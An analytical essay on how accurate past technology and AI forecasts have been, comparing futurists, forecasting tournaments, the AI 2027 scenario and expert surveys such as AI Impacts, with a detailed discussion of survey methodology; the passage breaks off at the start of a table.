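Karnofsky also cites a 2002 paper by Richard Albright on the forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the rest of the century. About 45% of them were accurate. Karnofsky mentions two more studies of old forecasts, with hit rates of 76% and 37%. Averaging the three rates would be meaningless, because a hit rate depends on what the forecaster chose to predict.

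The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his reported bets. He mostly bets against other people's extreme claims, which takes good judgement but rarely involves predicting when something new will arrive. Heinlein's correct predictions included one that nobody would invent time travel. On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong, whereas Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good hit rate, and Arb's difficulty ratings are guesses about what people found obvious decades ago.

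Survivorship bias raises some of the accuracy rates. None of the futurists on Wikipedia's list had a good record, so Luu added Yegge, Caplan and some Microsoft executives, whom he remembered as accurate. He acknowledges the bias, but his comparison can't show how many equally knowledgeable people were wrong and left no impression. The same bias can make a single futurist look accurate, because someone who gets only 4% of 500 predictions right still has 20 successes to advertise.

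Other success rates are lower because they leave out predictions that haven't come due. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who wanted people to settle in space, wrote mostly about the year 2081. Luu could grade only his predictions with earlier dates, such as that there would be many space colonies by about 2010, and found none that was right. O'Neill's score therefore covers only the changes he expected soonest. His later predictions may be no better, but they have a century to come true.

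Graders can also confuse an invention with its adoption. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but from this he concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. A grader could mark him right on price or wrong on household use. The problem was much larger in energy forecasting. Quartz notes that renewable energy costs fell faster than experts forecast, while adoption lagged behind. The same expert could therefore predict cheap solar panels too late and their widespread use too early.

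### Which mistakes keep coming back

Most of these records show overprecision. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of old technology forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside their ranges. The energy experts made this mistake even though they were forecasting no more than ten years ahead, and their ranges for 2030 are generally narrower than the models'. Clinical investigators were nearly certain of success more often than of failure, although most trials missed their recruitment targets and closed late.

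Kahn and Wiener may be another example. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reads their forecasts as claims of 90% to 95% confidence, which would make their 45% hit rate very poor. Karnofsky replies that being too sure is a separate fault from having nothing useful to say. If Kahn and Wiener had given each item on the same list a 45% probability, their hit rate would have matched their confidence exactly. Karnofsky is right, but the forecasts are useful only to readers who know to discount the confidence. Anyone who planned on nine items in ten coming true would have been badly misled.

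The direction of the error is much less consistent. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its author's reading rather than a systematic count, suggests that past futurists were good at seeing what would become possible but often expected it too soon, while respectable opinion at the time nearly always underestimated what would become possible. Luu's futurists mostly erred by expecting things too soon, such as ocean colonies before 2000 and paper-thin screens by 2005. But Dixon also greatly underestimated internet broadcasting, expecting thousands of amateurs to reach audiences of a few hundred at most.

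Pessimists can be too early as well, so hope can't be the only cause of early dates. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the dates to "1970s and 1980s".

The type of technology may help explain the direction of experts' errors. A clinical trial is a single project, and a delay in recruiting patients can hold up everything after it. Solar panels are small, identical products made by the million, which gives manufacturers many chances to improve them. For 2030, the models of Meng and colleagues forecast lower costs than experts do for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones. If the models are right, experts are too pessimistic about the costs of products like solar panels and too optimistic about those of large, complicated installations. The evidence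 is thin, though, and most of it comes from energy.

Adding a few years to every expert's date would have improved the forecasts for clinical trials but worsened those for wind power, while less confidence would have improved both.

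## How AI forecasts have turned out so far

The best-known AI forecasts whose deadlines have passed were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That meant 1985, so he was at least 41 years too early.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions, lists this as a miss under the name "Radiologists obsolete". That name suggests a prediction about jobs, but Hinton was predicting when software would read scans better than radiologists.

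Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and in 2024 that it would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The website AI Forecast Ledger counts both claims as misses, along with Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only other prediction it has settled so far, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was a hit. Because the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

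### Kurzweil's own grades and other people's

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* included separate lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, rated 78% of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely correct, 8% "essentially correct", 12% partly correct and 2% wrong.

"Essentially correct" meant that the prediction was still false but would come true within a few years. Kurzweil thought this was fair because he had made his predictions by decade. But for anyone studying timing, it counts a prediction as correct when its date was too early. He also interpreted his own words generously. He counted phones in shirt pockets and iPods pinned to blouses as fulfilling his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He complained, with some justice, that critics picked out his failures. One had listed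 five "false" predictions and only three accurate ones.

Stuart Armstrong, who ran the lifespan test, asked other people to grade the lists. According to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), they judged about half of the predictions for 2009 right and half wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for ten-year predictions. That is far below Kurzweil's own figure of 86%. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests that outside graders may be too harsh, because when they misunderstand an unclear prediction they grade a different claim, and most random claims about the future are false.

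For the 2019 list, volunteers graded 105 predictions, presented in random order, on a five-point scale. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told them to use their intuition when the wording was ambiguous. They judged only accuracy, so even a trivial prediction could count as true. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide on the rest.

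Kurzweil wrote both lists at the same time, so looking ten years further ahead cut his success rate from about half to about a quarter. But many of the 2019 failures came from the same mistake of expecting virtual reality to advance much faster than it did. He predicted, for example, that a phone call could fool someone into thinking the caller was in the room.

### Test scores that rose too fast

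Forecasts of specific achievements have a different record. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates for 32 milestones, including writing a high school essay and folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written in 2023, found that as a group they had got the timing "just right".

Forecasters did much worse in a contest that began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, used the forecasting platform Hypermind to commission forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks (standard tests). One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored about 7% on it. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50.3%. They had expected AI to pass 50% in 2025, so their signed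 error on the date was about +3 years.

Google's Minerva model alone accounted for the jump from 7% to 50%, and it came out around the deadline. If Google had published it a month later, the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Even so, their ranges were much too narrow and gave almost no probability to the gain that one good model could bring. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probability. But one participant, commenting on *AI Forecasting One Year In*, thought the result would very likely have fallen above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

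In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, fell at the 66th. Both are near the middle, where a good forecaster's results should often fall. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he ranked himself about level with the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. He placed the AI experts in another tournament below both, followed by that tournament's superforecasters (people selected for an excellent record on short-range questions) and then the Hypermind forecasters.

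This ranking is based on only two tests. The other tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its forecasts for 2024 by comparing them with what Metaculus expected in 2023. After the first year, he thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. He changed his mind when experts gave formal forecasts with a little money at stake and did better than the generalists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats his first impression without this correction.

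### The persuasion tournament

Steinhardt used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for comparison, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

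| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Even a good forecaster can give an outcome a 2.3% chance and then see it happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse. But the four weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores.

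On these four questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, compared with about 10% for superforecasters. But experts also expected more progress in green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress in general.

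The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The typical individual in either group didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat continuing the trend.

Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

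### Two panels, one good year

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

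However, the test had only 15 problems. A commenter pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and that four earlier models had each solved one. Together, those four had solved three different problems, so choosing the best model for each problem would already have scored 20%. The experts' forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was clearly too low, but going from two problems to five sounds less dramatic than reaching in 2025 a score forecast for 2030.

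The 421 people who took a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, made much better predictions for 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
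| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They greatly underestimated revenue, even though they expected AI to transform the world soon. This was partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, when many had assumed it would double or triple.

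The forecasters were also lucky with the survey's timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already beat the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

A forecaster who does well one year can still be wrong the next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, came third in the 2025 survey. She made new predictions in January 2026, and by early March her forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete already looked too conservative, as she reported in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

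### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. He used forecasts from the institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025, a survey of researchers, and his own earlier article. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

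| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

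Task length here means METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a given success rate. Todd's LiveCodeBench figure is higher than the institute's 33%, possibly because the problems in that test change over time.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, but he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of scores as rising by a fixed number of points, but a rise from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

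AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic, with its median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years, but if the proof holds, the survey's median date was about 28 years too late.

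The comparison has serious weaknesses. The institute wrote the panel's questions, mostly about things that are already measured, and Todd chose which ones to discuss. Most of those he chose are about benchmarks and revenue. He says most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now. The misses he lists also share a cause, because anyone who doubted that the faster trend would continue was bound to guess too low on several benchmarks at once.

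Grading forecasts early also biases the results. A record score can only rise, so a forecast is clearly too low once the record passes it, but nobody can show that a forecast for December was too high until December is over. Todd published in October, and the institute pointed out the experts' error on LiveCodeBench about a year before that question closed.

Company leaders' forecasts have to be judged from public statements, which rarely include probabilities. Todd says that when leaders predicted something within six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen. He calls this only a little too optimistic, but a delay of up to a year is large for a six-month forecast. Nor can six-month predictions show whether longer forecasts would slip by the same amount of time or in the same proportion. If a leader says in late 2026 that AGI is two years away, a delay of up to a year would put it between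 late 2028 and late 2029. If forecasts instead take up to three times as long as predicted, it could arrive as late as 2032.

### How closely the world has followed AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes AI progress month by month, so its pace can be compared with that of real progress. The AI Futures Project first estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later put the figure at about 75%. Todd, citing the project's most recent update before November, gives 70% to 90%.

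At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen in May 2028. At 75% it would happen in December 2027, and at 90% in about July 2027. These errors are small next to Simon's, though the authors were grading themselves and had to combine very different measures into one number. Revenue, for instance, was well ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

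Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts because of a report on Anthropic that METR published on November 5. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

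Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which was Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave them dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

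The estimate that moved the forecast is uncertain, and outsiders can't check it. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration throughout that range, it was speeding up progress by about 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the low end would be far less surprising. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

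Others who follow the field closely changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely, and he worried that some people were overreacting. The AI Futures Project has a much better record on AI than most forecasters, but its new date has yet to be tested, and it has moved its dates later and then earlier again within a year.

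### Minutes instead of hours

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the graphs behind these forecasts are misleading. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, he uses data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. On real work, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

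Extrapolating from benchmarks gives much longer tasks. Naam estimated METR's time horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. His estimates were about six hours for Google, 41 times Google's figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times OpenAI's figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high by this measure.

Part of the gap arises because METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. *AI 2027* used METR's scale and warned that real work could differ. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too high.

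A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, companies would reach today's benchmark figure in about 20 months, so the gap alone would delay a forecast by less than two years. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

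The company data also have problems. Staff choose which tasks to give to AI, and they may choose harder ones as the models improve. Success rates at a given task length would then rise slowly even if the models were improving quickly. The OpenAI series covers less than a year, and Google has published figures for only one period. Anthropic, whose acceleration prompted the November forecasts, has released nothing as detailed. Naam criticises Anthropic for this, but without its data his figures can't directly contradict METR's estimate. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic.

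Naam's evidence and Todd's can both be right, because forecasters may have underestimated benchmark scores while overestimating how much those scores mean for daily work. Richard Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, where he agrees that people who predicted rapid improvement have been right but asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

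### From a test score to a date for AGI

A forecast of AGI can combine a guess about when AI will master certain benchmarks with a guess about how much longer it will need before it can do real jobs. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to master the benchmarks in 2030 and AGI to follow 15 years later, in 2045. If AI masters them in 2026 instead, the forecaster could move AGI up to 2041, or could decide that the tests were easier than they looked, lengthen the gap to 19 years and keep 2045. The benchmark result alone isn't enough to tell which response is correct.

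People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who then expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They differ mainly over how much benchmarks show about progress towards AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made slightly less accurate forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

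*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking which kinds of forecaster do best on AI questions six to 24 months ahead, and using the results to decide how much weight to give their longer-range forecasts. This assumes that skill at one range carries over to the other, and the evidence so far isn't encouraging. In the persuasion tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. But those views were about risk, not dates, and the short-run questions covered many subjects besides AI, so the result doesn't rule out the approach.

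It can be hard to tell whether AI has reached even a narrow milestone, and a claim that AGI has arrived will be much harder to judge. The institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on its test. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving.

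Forecasts that put AGI in the middle of the century can't be confirmed yet, though an early arrival could soon prove them wrong. Participants in the persuasion tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about which group understands AGI better.

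## What expert surveys say about AI dates, and why they disagree

Surveys show what a large group of researchers expects, including people who would never publish a date, but they can't show when AGI will arrive. AI Impacts has run the longest series, asking AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. Its most recent results are in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which was published in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024.

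| Survey | Researchers | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Sources differ by a year on the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that reported the newest results, gives 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports a date 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's, which implies 2060 for the 2022 survey. The difference is probably due to rounding.

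### From an invitation to a date

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach from a set of leading publication venues to take its survey. In 2022 it used two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 it has used six venues. For the newest survey it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed the answers of 1,580.

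AI Impacts keeps its survey invitations vague about the topic so that people with strong views about AI risk are not especially likely to reply. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", according to the group's *FAQ*. The group also pays respondents, sends many reminders, and tests its questions by having people think aloud while answering.

The survey software randomly gives each respondent one of two question formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents name the number of years until the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of labour. Half of the respondents therefore never name a 50% date.

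To combine the two formats, AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three points, then averages the curves' probabilities that the event will have happened by each year. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of the event happening by 2047 at 10%, 45% and 95%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, although that isn't the median date for any of the three.

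### How much the analysis changes the date

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the result depends on these steps. He found that many of the fitted curves misrepresented people's answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

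But when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, the group's dates hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones made little difference to the average.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. Suppose eight out of ten researchers give full automation a 2% chance by 2060, and the other two give it 90%. The average is about 20%, but the median is 2%. The real answers for 2040 and 2060 followed a similar pattern, with most near zero and a few far above it, so averaging makes early automation look more likely than the typical respondent thinks it is. For distant years, a minority who still give low probabilities pull the average down.

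| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 isn't a date that researchers had in mind. It appears because some of the fitted curves stay low for centuries, and while they do, the average can't reach 80%. (Adamczewski's table has 2110 as the 50% date for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

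Averaging the years themselves would be far worse. In the fixed-probabilities format, a few enormous answers raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

Statisticians sometimes recommend another method, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. This gives extreme answers more influence than an ordinary average does. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first forecast falls to 0.1%, the ordinary average drops to 5.05% and the geometric result to 1.0%. But a single 0% pulls the group's forecast to zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could use the method only after replacing the most extreme answers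 with milder ones, and the result depended heavily on how mild he made them.

Adamczewski got his own date of 2073 by pooling the two questions and using the median. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, so there is no better reason to treat 2073 as the researchers' date than 2047. He suggests that a very short summary should say experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That range is better than a single year, but it leaves out 40% of the probability, half of it before 2048.

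### One achievement with two dates

High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are nearly the same achievement by definition, but in the newest survey the forecast date for full automation is 56 years later.

The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. This table shows the 2023 medians, with the range for the middle 70% of respondents in brackets.

| Question | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
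|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |

The questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Worries about war or a ban on AI could therefore push back the date for full automation, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of fifty years. Respondents also answer the question about full automation after a series of questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver. Having just thought about why surgery is hard to automate, they may find it easier to imagine some occupation that machines will never master. The word "task", by contrast, may suggest the kind of short, well-defined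 problem that AI already solves well.

Portfolio reports that the people who ran the newest survey don't know why the gap is so large. The gap has shrunk from 77 years in 2016 to 56 in 2024, but this doesn't mean that researchers now treat the two events more alike. In 2016 researchers expected to wait 45 years for high-level machine intelligence and 122 for full automation, or 2.7 times as long. In 2024 they expected to wait 18 and 74 years, or 4.1 times as long.

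Quoting only one of the dates can make researchers seem much more or less optimistic about AI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the earlier date, one gave both, and 13 gave neither. People who cite a survey can also change its definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is Müller and Bostrom's definition from their older survey, and it is a much easier standard to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply.

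Question format affects forecasts even when the event is the same. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median researcher in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years. In the fixed-years format, the median was only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The survey assigned formats at random, so the difference must come from the wording rather than the people. Perhaps people who see a particular year begin by doubting that the event could happen so soon. A survey that used only one format could have reported a date around 2043 or around 2063, depending on which format it used.

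### Who doesn't answer

A 10% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The results would still be skewed if the people who reply expect different dates from those who don't.

AI Impacts can check for response bias only on traits it can look up. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who responded expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did. This makes the published date a little too late. If, for example, 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia, they would make up about 34% of respondents. Even if their dates were 44 years earlier than everyone else's, which was the largest regional gap in the 2016 survey,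 restoring them to 40% would move a simple average of the dates by less than three years.

Women were only about 66% as likely to respond, but they made up about a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have changed the date much either. AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, so few of them can have been safety researchers. These checks can't show whether people declined because of their opinions. Based on an informal poll, AI Impacts suggests that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though it doubts the share is that high.

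According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its contact addresses. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of AI-driven explosive growth than those at the companies. Including more company staff would therefore probably make the survey's date earlier.

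However, adding company researchers wouldn't make the date much earlier unless there were a great many of them. Suppose the 2023 survey had added enough to make up a tenth of the sample, and they gave high-level machine intelligence a 95% chance of arriving by 2047. The average for that year would rise from 50% to 54.5%. The published curve climbs by nearly two percentage points a year just before 2047, so the 50% date would come only two or three years sooner. If company researchers also know more than the other respondents, their answers deserve extra weight, which a survey that counts everyone equally can't give them.

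### Disagreement behind the median

Researchers' answers differ from one another far more than the median changes between surveys. The median moved by five years between the last two surveys. When respondents in 2023 gave the number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, 15% said seven or less (2030 or earlier) and another 15% said fifty or more (2073 or later).

Pooling both questions gives an even wider spread. A quarter of respondents put the chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%. Saying only that experts expect AI in the 2040s hides this disagreement.

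Graphs of the survey results can encourage this mistake. AI Impacts used to shade a narrow band around its average curve to mark a 95% confidence interval. The band showed how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much researchers disagreed. With thousands of respondents, a survey can measure the average very precisely even if hardly anyone agrees with it. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the whole graph.

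Some of the spread may come from unstable opinions instead of real disagreement. A researcher who would say 20 years in one format and 40 in the other doesn't have a settled date. But wording can't explain the range from 7 to 50 years, because those respondents all answered the same question in the same format. Respondents also disagreed about the single job of retail salesperson. The middle half gave anything from a 30% to a 90% chance that machines could do it by 2043, so the difficulty of imagining AI that can do everything isn't the only cause of the spread.

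A more recent but much weaker source is an online poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, described in Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% said it was impossible. The median answer therefore fell between about 2029 and 2031, but more than half of respondents also thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. So small a poll can't establish a date for the field, though it does suggest that researchers can disagree about whether AGI exists even when given the same definition.

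### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel new questions every month and occasionally repeats old ones. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, along with a separate group from the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against how well people did them in 2025. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

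This is a demanding definition. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but was only average at teaching would not meet it, nor would one that could do everything but cost ten times as much as a person. However, the definition requires no physical work, while high-level machine intelligence covers every task, so neither standard is just a harder version of the other.

Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

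| Answer | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
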